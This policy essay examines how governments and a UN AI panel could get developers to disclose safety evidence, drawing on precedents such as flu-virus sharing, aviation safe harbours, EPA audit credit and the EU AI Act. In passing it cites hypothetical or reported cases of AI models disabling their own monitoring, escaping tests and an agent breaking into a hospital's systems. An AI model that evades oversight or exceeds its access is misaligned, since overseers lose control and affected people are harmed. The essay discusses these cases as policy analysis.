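One argument for letting company employees help write panel reports is that they know what a test can and cannot show. An engineer who has trained a model can tell the other authors that a strange result probably comes from a scoring error. Engineers on the ozone panel could similarly tell governments which solvents worked. Many leading researchers work for companies, so excluding them would also leave the panel with fewer people who understand the newest systems.

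A developer with an employee on the panel might share more readily, but its competitors might share less because a rival's employee would read their results. Having company authors also makes a favourable finding less valuable to the developer it concerns. In the same calculation, a developer with a score of 90 and a disclosure cost of 20 ended up with 70 when readers believed the panel. If readers suspect that companies helped write the finding, they might value the developer at only 70, midway between its true score and the average of 50. Subtracting the disclosure cost then leaves it with 50, no more than if nobody had shared. Britain made a similar point when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, calling trust in their independence one of the "essential ingredients" for the reports to be widely used, according to Digital Watch.

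A developer's employee can help a panel as a witness, with less influence than an author would have. Under IARC's rules for invited specialists, an engineer could explain her company's tests, answer questions and point out factual errors, then leave before the authors judged the evidence. The panel could publish her suggested corrections with the authors' replies, after removing anything confidential. The company could not draft the definitions, but it could still argue for the ones it preferred.

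| Role of companies | Who judges the evidence | Likely effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside experts, from public material | Little confidential sharing, because a company could not correct mistakes |
| Witnesses | Outside experts, after questioning the company | Moderate to high among companies confident of their record |
| Authors | Outside experts and company employees | Higher for a company with a seat, but lower for its rivals |

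Treating companies as witnesses is probably the best rule for evidence about their own models and those of direct competitors. Company employees could still write about subjects in which their employer has little at stake. For example, a medical imaging expert at Google DeepMind could help with a chapter on farming without raising much concern. On the present UN Panel, a few members would have to withdraw from particular discussions, but they would not have to resign.

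Under the witness rule, a developer could still run ten tests and share only seven. The panel could ask each developer to list every test it ran on a subject, including those it won't share, and have a senior employee sign the list. The panel should also choose its questions before it sees any company documents, with help from critics and people who use the models. Otherwise it may end up writing about whatever the documents cover best.

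When confidential evidence matters to a finding, the panel could state its conclusion twice, once based on public evidence alone and once based on everything it has read. For example, it might write that public tests give it moderate confidence that current models give novices little help with biological weapons, and that confidential results lower that confidence. If the JMPR had done this with glyphosate, readers could have seen how far its conclusion depended on company studies they could not read. A developer could accept this more easily than publishing its results, although it could no longer quietly share only good news.

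## Would reciprocity, safe harbours and regulatory credit be enough?

A developer that lists every test it ran can no longer show only the flattering ones, so it will want to know what it gets in return. Governments have already had to persuade virus laboratories, pilots, banks and chemical plants to share information. They have sometimes offered reciprocity, in which the contributor receives something comparable. They have also offered safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use information against whoever shared it under set conditions, and regulatory credit, which is lighter or faster treatment by a regulator.

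### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

For decades, laboratories around the world sent flu viruses free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and drug companies used them to make vaccines. Indonesia withheld its samples of H5N1 bird flu for most of 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. The virologist Malik Peiris explains in *One world, one health* that Indonesia could not afford a vaccine that a company had developed from an Indonesian virus.

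WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, describe its two standard contracts. One covers transfers between laboratories in the network. The other requires any outsider that receives a virus from the network, such as a vaccine maker, to give WHO something in return. Hampton (2023) writes in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* that the outsider has to pick at least two benefits from a list. Vaccine makers typically promise WHO at least 10% of their output during a pandemic, donated or sold at an affordable price, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution, which WHO spends on preparing countries for a pandemic.

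WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* lists more than 100 signed contracts with parties outside its network, $350 million in contributions and promises of about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. That is a respectable record for a non-treaty arrangement. But Hampton considers the promised vaccines insufficient, and no flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies would deliver them. Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported that the contributions depend on companies' own assessment of whether they used the network.

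The framework has a gap that matters for AI. Companies can increasingly design vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which they can download without signing anything. Hampton calls this a benefit-sharing loophole, although she notes that the major flu vaccine makers have signed contracts that bind them even if they use only the sequence.

WHO's members are trying to extend the exchange to other diseases. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. Under the plan, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 assembly. In mid-November they promised a text for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to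 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

One dispute is about whether anyone can make manufacturers take part in the pathogen-sharing system. The European Union told negotiators that the system "can only encourage, as opposed to compel or coerce" (Health Policy Watch, *Countries Criticise ‘Inadequate’ Pathogen-Sharing Draft Annex at Start of Text-Based Talks*). The South Centre (2025), which represents developing countries, proposed that governments buy only from manufacturers that join.

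### What a panel could give back

Like Indonesia, which withheld bird flu samples while seeking better access to vaccines, an AI developer holds something others need and can refuse to share it. The panel would have to offer a benefit that only contributors receive. Its main product, a public report, would not be enough, because developers can read it whether or not they contribute.

A panel could offer developers warnings about threats in return for their evidence. But the six members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks, so the warnings would mainly help developers outside it, such as Mistral or DeepSeek. The panel would also need permission to share a jailbreak from whoever found it, and an American company may not want to help DeepSeek.

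Comparison with peers would probably appeal to more developers. If the six jailbreak rates from the earlier example (2%, 4%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 33%) were for models already on sale, the panel could tell the developer at 9% that it ranked fifth and that the median of the other five was 5%. The developer's head of safety could use this to ask the board for more money. The panel could publish the range and privately give each contributor only its own rank, so that companies would not know much more than the governments the panel works for.

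This only works if enough developers take part. A lone contributor learns nothing, and if only two take part, each can work out the other's rate. The panel could avoid both problems by asking for data only once five developers had signed a promise to contribute.

Early access to the findings is a weaker incentive. A developer would like a week to prepare its response to a critical chapter, but a panel ought to let any company correct factual errors about itself, whether or not it contributed evidence. A listed company would also have to stop its staff from trading on what they read.

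### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The crew told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

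The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it was also the agency that punished them, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's staff read each report, remove anything that identifies the people involved and warn the industry about hazards.

If a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it within 10 days, the FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, unqualified pilots or anyone the FAA found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the report itself against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

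NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received over 106,000 reports in 2023 and has received more than two million in all. NASA states that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't show how much of the reporting is due to immunity, because electronic filing has also made reporting easier and some pilots may file mainly because they expect to be caught.

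Denmark is a better test. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents in confidence and without punishment. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15. But the new law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to immunity.

The UN Panel could be as neutral as NASA, since it cannot punish anyone. The comparison is otherwise weaker, because the reports NASA receives come "from individuals and not business entities", as it told the White House budget office. Removing names can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but it does little to disguise a frontier developer when there are only a handful. A panel could invite reports from individual engineers, but an engineer would mostly fear her employer, and no promise from a regulator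 would stop that company from suing her for breach of confidence.

### Banks, malware and a law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what AI companies would want because it protects businesses. A bank that finds new malware on its computers can send a description to the government or to other banks. If it follows the law's procedures, it gets several protections:

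- Nobody can sue the bank for having shared the description.
- Exchanging it with competitors for cybersecurity purposes does not break federal antitrust law.
- Giving it to the government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Regulators may not use it to take action against the bank's lawful activities, although it may inform new rules on computer security.

The law protects only the act of sharing. If the malware got in because the bank had ignored security updates for a year, its customers can still sue over that.

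Evidence that these protections increased sharing is mixed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations, in a November letter, credited the law with giving companies the legal certainty to share quickly, but these associations represent the companies it protects. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat descriptions passing through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop seems to have occurred because one large federal contributor stopped sharing, and companies may have kept sharing privately. But the legal protection did not change during those years, so it evidently was not enough to sustain sharing through the government's system.

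The law may also not last. It lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025 and again in early 2026, and now expires on 11 December 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a lawyer planning several years of cooperation with a panel could not be sure that later disclosures would be.

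An AI developer could perhaps use the law to share a jailbreak, since the definition of a threat includes methods of defeating a security control. It would have more trouble using the law to share evidence that a model switched off its own monitoring when nobody was attacking it. The law covers sharing with American authorities and non-federal bodies such as companies, but the UN probably doesn't fit any of its categories.

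A 2022 law on cyber incidents gives stronger protection. American courts may not admit the reports that companies file under it as evidence, or order anyone to produce them. The same applies to drafts written solely to prepare a report, but the opposing side in a lawsuit can still obtain any other document about the incident. Congress gave this protection to companies that it was also requiring to report. The rule implementing this requirement will probably arrive in early 2027 and require most reports within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

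### Smaller fines for polluters who confess

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has given credit to companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, a company should report a violation within 21 days of finding it and generally fix it within 60. The company must report it before an inspector or a claimant would have found it. The agency excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

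Suppose a factory ran for two years without a required filter. The EPA would normally demand $1 million for the seriousness of the violation, plus the $300,000 the factory saved by not buying the filter. If the factory found the problem through a regular audit, reported it and met the other conditions, it would pay only the $300,000. If it met those conditions but found the problem by chance, the $1 million would fall by 75%, and it would pay $550,000 in total. The EPA can also waive the charge for the savings if they were insignificant, but otherwise the company must pay it even after reporting the violation.

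*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed, or if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Both legal protection and the fear of getting caught therefore seem to have increased sharing.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA in return for regulatory credit with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor and often concerned paperwork. An AI panel that offered similar credit could receive many reports of minor problems, such as rude chatbot replies.

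### Credit for AI developers in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union already gives AI developers some regulatory credit. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for meeting developers' duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter promises to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses serious risks, and to tell it about serious incidents.

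In return, the Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories kept to the code, and might take their commitments into account when setting fines. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Companies that refused to sign would have to show some other way of complying and could expect more questions.

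OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese frontier developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025. The regulatory credit for signing may have helped persuade the signatories, but they had to comply with the AI Act anyway, so signing mostly saved them the work of devising their own way to comply.

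The EU's code of practice gives developers no credit for helping the UN Panel, which did not exist when the experts finished the code. The AI Office could change this with little effort by accepting one safety report for both purposes. A developer that had already written the report for the AI Office could then send the Panel a version without its trade secrets.

California considered a much larger reward. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers a defence against certain lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their model, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If a certified agent had broken into the hospital's computers, the developer could have cited its certificate, and the hospital might have lost even if it proved the damage.

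Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not include that defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The audit may help either the developer or the hospital, depending on what it found. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an official auditor.

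The final law therefore gives a developer little reason to show an auditor anything embarrassing. It also doesn't mention international panels. A developer could try to show a jury that it had cooperated with the UN, but the judge might well exclude this as irrelevant.

### A safe harbour for a panel, in plain terms

The best features of these schemes would fit on one page. A country that wanted its developers to share evidence could pass a law along these lines:

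1. This law applies to panels that the government has put on a public list because they can keep secrets.
2. No court may admit a document that a developer wrote solely for a listed panel, or order anyone to produce it. The same applies to the panel's notes and questions.
3. Giving any document to a listed panel does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
4. Regulators may not use what the panel received to punish the developer that sent it. They may use it to write rules for everyone.
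5. The protection covers faults that the developer reports within 30 days of confirming them. It does not cover crimes, false statements, or events that had already hurt someone when the developer reported them.
6. Everything else stays available to courts and regulators, including existing documents, test logs and witnesses. The developer must keep the records behind each report for five years.

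Suppose the engineer's company confirms in March that the model disabled its monitoring, and sends a listed panel a four-page account within the 30 days. When the hospital sues in August, it cannot get the account or the panel's notes, but it can still get the engineer's memo and the logs, and question the engineer under oath.

The company still faces the lawsuit, but sharing has made its position only slightly worse. In the earlier calculation, a memo that would cost $100 million in court had a 5% chance of surfacing if the company kept quiet and a 50% chance if it told a panel. Leaving aside any penalty for concealment, telling the panel added $45 million to the expected cost. If the safe harbour cut the 50% chance to 10%, telling the panel would add only $5 million.

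The 30-day reporting deadline is a compromise. Pilots get 10 days to report and polluters get 21, but a developer may need longer to work out whether a strange result is a real fault or a scoring error. But if every report arrived a year late, the panel could not warn anyone in time.

### Who would have to grant it

No panel can make this promise itself. The UN's immunity covers only the UN's own copies, and a judge in San Francisco follows American rules of evidence, which a UN General Assembly resolution wouldn't change.

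| Where | Who would have to act | What they could offer |
|---|---|---|
| All American courts | Congress | The whole page, as with the cyber incident reports |
| American regulators only | The FTC and other agencies | A policy of not using panel reports, which later officials could drop |
| California's own courts | The state legislature | Protection from many lawsuits in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are based |
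| European Union | EU lawmakers and national parliaments | Limits on what courts and the AI Office may demand or use |
| China | The national legislature and security authorities | Clearance in advance under the secrecy and data laws |

Congress matters most for American developers because private claimants as well as regulators can sue them. European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American courts, but from December 2026 EU countries must apply a new law on defective products, including software, that lets judges order companies to hand over evidence.

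Chinese developers probably fear prosecution more than lawsuits, and Clause 2 would not help a manager who worries that officials will call his test log a state secret.

Aviation shows how countries could coordinate legal protection for shared evidence. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for protecting safety reports. Its members put these into national law, but can notify the agency if their own rules differ. An AI agreement could work this way, but it would take years. In the meantime, a developer that operates in 50 countries could still face a court in one that had not agreed to protect the evidence it shared.

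### Does this shield wrongdoing?

A lawyer for the hospital would say that the safe harbour keeps the developer's most honest account of the fault from the jury. The memo the jury can see might be two vague paragraphs, while the account for the panel explains exactly what went wrong and who decided to release the model anyway. A company could even tell its engineers to write less down and save the details for the panel.

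The usual reply is that the underlying facts can still be proved with other evidence. If radar data shows that the pilot entered restricted airspace, the FAA can use that data. The hospital can have its own expert read the logs and reconstruct most of what the panel learned. Without a safe harbour, the company might never have written the detailed account, in which case the safe harbour doesn't leave the hospital worse off.

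This reply is convincing only if the other evidence still exists. A hospital can ask for the logs of 200 test runs, but it cannot use them if the developer has deleted them, so clause 6 requires the developer to keep five years of records. The hospital also has to pay someone to read the logs, which a large health system could afford more easily than a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot.

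Clause 4 has a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator opens an investigation shortly after a panel receives a damaging report. The developer will claim that someone leaked the report, and the case may stall while lawyers argue about how the regulator got its information. The clause should let the regulator continue if it can show that its information came from an independent source, such as a customer complaint.

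A safe harbour can also protect a company that profits from the fault it reports. A pilot gains nothing by flying into restricted airspace, but a developer that releases a faulty model two months early may earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and could avoid the penalty by confessing promptly. The EPA's approach of waiving the punishment but taking back the profit would also work here, although the profit from an early release would be much harder to calculate than the profit from a missing pollution filter.

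### How much the inducements could change

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what the three inducements could achieve together. In it, a developer lost 20 points out of 100 by sharing, and developers with scores above 40 shared. Suppose 8 of the 20 points are legal risk and a safe harbour removes half of them. Comparison with peers might be worth 3 points and regulatory credit 5.

| Inducements on offer | Net cost of sharing | Share that discloses |
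|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60% |
| Safe harbour | 16 | 68% |
| Safe harbour and peer comparison | 13 | 74% |
| All three | 8 | 84% |

These guesses may be generous, since no government has yet offered the safe harbour or any credit for helping a panel. Even under these guesses, the 16% of developers with the worst records would not share. The model also assumes that sharing has the same drawbacks for every developer. But a developer with alarming results has more to fear from lawsuits, and the exclusions that make a safe harbour acceptable to the public would often leave that developer unprotected.

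More generous terms might persuade some developers to share evidence, but they would also let off the companies that most deserve punishment. Short and Toffel's finding suggests inspections as an alternative, but the UN Panel has no inspectors, so governments would have to apply that pressure.

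## Could market access be made conditional on disclosure?

Even a government without inspectors can pressure a developer by barring it from the market. In the earlier calculation, the inducements left out the 16% of developers with the worst records. People who favour compulsion argue that such a developer will share fully only if it would otherwise lose customers. The company whose safeguards failed 33% of the time would never volunteer that figure. If European hospitals and banks could not buy its model until it handed over the results, it would have to weigh the embarrassment against the lost sales.

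The European Union comes closest to having such a rule, although a regulator receives the evidence and not a panel.

### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also look for and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the leading models exceed.

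The European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties in steps:

- *Documents.* Under Article 91 it may request a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline. It may also request information that the EU's own scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, needs for its tasks.
- *Evaluations.* If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
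- *Corrective measures.* Under Article 93 the Commission may ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
- *Fines.* Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can incur a fine for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

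Developers of open-weight models get a partial exemption. If they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and basic information about it, they need not prepare the technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

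These powers have a large gap for unreleased models, the ones a panel would most want evidence about. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. A developer that uses a dangerous model only inside the company may therefore not have to disclose anything until something goes wrong.

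### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then. The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

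Some of the requests asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. According to Mondaq, the others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or talked to the AI Office informally. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. They included Chinese companies, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

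The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which was a little misleading. Under other parts of the Act, companies can ignore a simple request without penalty. But Article 91 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

No recipient is publicly known to have refused. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that her staff were analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents, as the law requires. But on 6 November the Commission had sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk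 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said secrecy was not the only reason, because companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. Threatening fines may persuade companies to keep logs in future, but it cannot recover information they never recorded.

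The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies had volunteered. The best evidence that compulsion yields more information is indirect. The AI Office made formal requests after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. When Virkkunen spoke in November, a formal investigation was only a possible next step. Developers have answered questions under threat of a fine, but none has yet had to choose between disclosure and leaving Europe.

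### Could Brussels pass the evidence on?

The Commission probably cannot give a developer's confidential documents to the UN Panel without the developer's consent. Under Article 78 of the Act, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the law must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. The Commission may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed an agreement to protect it, but the UN Panel is not a regulator and does not belong to a country.

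Article 91 is another obstacle. It lets the Commission request documents to check whether a developer complies with the Act, or to help the EU's scientific panel do its work. The Commission could not lawfully request them just to supply the United Nations.

An expert who serves on both bodies could not pass the evidence from one to the other either. According to Punto Informatico, the EU's scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel. Springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* allows only the expert leading a piece of work and its contributors to see requested documents, for a limited time. The lead expert must declare that the information will be used only for the stated purposes. If Bengio read an incident log for the EU panel, he could not use it in the UN Panel's report.

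Some legal routes remain. A developer could choose to send the Panel the file it had prepared for the Commission. The Commission could publish findings that reveal no secrets, such as the number of serious incidents in Europe and how many involved an agent escaping from a test. Article 78 also permits official warnings, which could disclose a grave danger described in the file.

A permanent channel would need a change in the law, and the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, already contains a suitable model. Article 120 allows the EU's chemicals agency to give confidential information to an international organization under an agreement with the EU, provided that the agreement is for cooperation on chemicals law and the organization protects the information. A similar clause in the AI Act could name the UN, but the Panel would first need secrecy rules, which it lacks.

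### "No data, no market"

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it in the EU, under a rule headed "No data, no market" (Article 5). The registration must contain data on the substance's properties and hazards, and larger tonnages require more data.

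Before REACH, European authorities usually could not demand more tests on the roughly 100,000 substances already on sale in 1981 without evidence of a danger. They often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. Panels on AI have much the same problem. REACH reversed the burden of proof by requiring companies to supply the data or stop selling the substance. The deadlines for registering existing substances fell between 2010 and 2018, and companies eventually registered more than 20,000.

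Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer can release a model without approval, and the Commission has to ask for most of the evidence afterwards. A model could therefore be on the market for months before the Commission read its test results. A rule modelled on REACH would make the developer file a complete set of results before launch. It would also delay launches, which matters much more for a model that may be obsolete in a year than for a solvent that a company will sell for decades.

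REACH also shows that a market rule makes companies file something, but that the files are useful only if regulators check them regularly. Companies filled some registrations with weak arguments that they could skip a test because a similar substance had passed it. German government scientists who examined files on high-volume chemicals found inadequate data in many of them. The agency originally had to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the Commission raised this to 20% in 2020.

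### The chemical industry and the weapons treaty

REACH depends on the size of one market. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, instead used trade limits to put pressure on governments that stayed outside the treaty. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. Since April 2000, the ban has also covered a second group, which includes ingredients for pesticides, inks and flame retardants. Members may sell non-members a third group, common industrial chemicals, only if the buyer's government certifies that nobody will use them for weapons.

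The treaty was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. If the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would lose customers to German and Japanese competitors.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main lobby group, warned that this could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports. It urged the Senate to approve a treaty that would let international inspectors into its members' plants. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before the deadline.

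The trade limits mainly gave companies a reason to press reluctant senators before a fixed date. The association had already supported the treaty for years, had helped negotiators design the inspections and did not want the public to associate its members with poison gas. The potential loss of $600 million was only about 1% of American chemical exports. Such a small loss could matter because the treaty's confidentiality rules had already made inspection tolerable.

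AI developers might react similarly. An American company that wanted to keep its European customers would have a reason to ask the US government for permission to share evidence. At present, it is easier for the company to cite export law and not ask.

### Products withheld from Europe

Technology companies have often kept products out of the EU, so the Commission has to take the possibility seriously.

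| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023, in 180 countries | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Objections to training on Europeans' posts |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Meta called EU regulation unpredictable |
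| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition rules on opening Apple's systems to rivals |

These companies complained about privacy and competition law, and none said it was protecting confidential safety evidence. Google's and Apple's products and Meta's assistant all reached Europe within about 18 months, which suggests that companies use delay to bargain and seldom want to leave Europe for good. European users still lose out during the delays, and companies can hope that those users will complain to Brussels.

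Europe lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic withdrew them to comply with the American directive, not because of Europe's own rules. Virkkunen protested that Europe was not "a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

### Who has customers to lose

The threat of losing access to the European market works best on large American companies. In 2024, Alphabet earned 29% of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned almost a quarter of its revenue in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to European businesses, which could switch to Mistral or to a competitor that had complied. A company preparing to list its shares would find it particularly awkward to explain to investors why it had left Europe.

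China cannot use its market in this way against American developers because they have so little business there. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic does not offer its models there. The Chinese government can close the market to its own companies and already requires tests and filings from them before launch, but that evidence goes to the government rather than to a panel.

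Europe has much less leverage over many Chinese developers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had few paying customers in Italy to lose, and anyone there could still download the model's weights.

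The AI Act covers a model that a company gives away as part of its business, but a recall would not reach the copies people already had. The fine may not deter a smaller company much either. A developer with sales below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million, and the Commission would struggle to collect it from a company with no European assets. But Meta, with sales of about $165 billion in 2024, would face up to about $5 billion for breaking the same rules with an open model.

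Customers are a better source of pressure on open-weight developers. A European bank that builds a service on a Chinese model needs to know how the model behaves, and under the Commission's guidelines it may take on the developer's duties if the developer has excluded the EU from its licence. If the bank could not get test results from one developer, it might choose another's model. This would affect Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, much sooner than a laboratory that earns nothing there.

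### When a developer would rather leave

A developer will disclose if the market is worth more to it than compliance and disclosure together cost. Call the profit from the market *P*, the cost of preparing the evidence *C* and the disclosure cost *D*. The developer stays and shares if

*P* > *C* + *D*.

If the only penalty for withholding evidence is a fine, *F*, the developer can pay it and keep selling without sharing, which leaves it with *P* − *F*. It then shares only if *C* + *D* is also smaller than *F*.

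Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in the EU. Its worldwide sales are $50 billion, so the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Preparing any of the evidence costs $0.1 billion. It expects to lose $0.4 billion by sharing test results, $1.6 billion by sharing logs that contain its models' raw reasoning, and $2.5 billion by sharing training methods.

Now suppose Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea adopt the same rule as the EU. The developer makes $3.5 billion in the five markets together. Extra readers and paperwork add $0.3 billion to the cost of sharing each kind of evidence.

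| Evidence | Total cost in the EU alone | If the EU only fines | If the EU would close its market | If all five would close theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | $0.5 billion | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Logs with raw reasoning | $1.7 billion | Pays the fine | Shares | Shares |
| Training methods | $2.6 billion | Pays the fine | Leaves | Shares |

The amounts are invented and cover a single year. A company that looked further ahead would share more readily, because it loses a secret once but earns the profit every year. The Commission could also fine it again.

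The coalition works because each member adds to the profits a developer would lose by refusing to disclose, while most of the harm from disclosure stays the same. Once a developer has shown its training methods to one trustworthy reader, showing them to a second adds only the risk of another leak. Small countries gain the most from joining. If the developer earned $0.2 billion in Canada, it would leave rather than share even its test results with Canada alone, but it would share them with a coalition that included Canada.

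The members would have to accept the same file, since answering five different questionnaires could burden the developer more than having extra readers would. They could also appoint one international panel to read it for all of them. Market access would then depend on disclosure to a panel, though probably not the UN Panel, which would no longer be purely scientific if it could shut a company out of five markets.

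No such coalition exists. On 1 December 2026 several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, and Hungary proposed putting external evaluators inside developers' laboratories (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Virkkunen has raised the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk. South Korea has had an AI law since January 2026, but none of the other three countries has a comparable one for frontier models.

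The example also assumes that the developer is free to share. If the US government forbids the developer to send a document abroad, it cannot meet the disclosure condition, however much the market is worth.

### What compulsion could spoil

Developers may comply as narrowly as they can, by running fewer tests that they would have to report or by answering only what the Commission asks. Several European non-profits complain in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to check claims such as test results and computing use. The AI Office has limited staff for this. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, as etailment's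 *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Once it can repeat a developer's tests, a false or selective answer will be much riskier.

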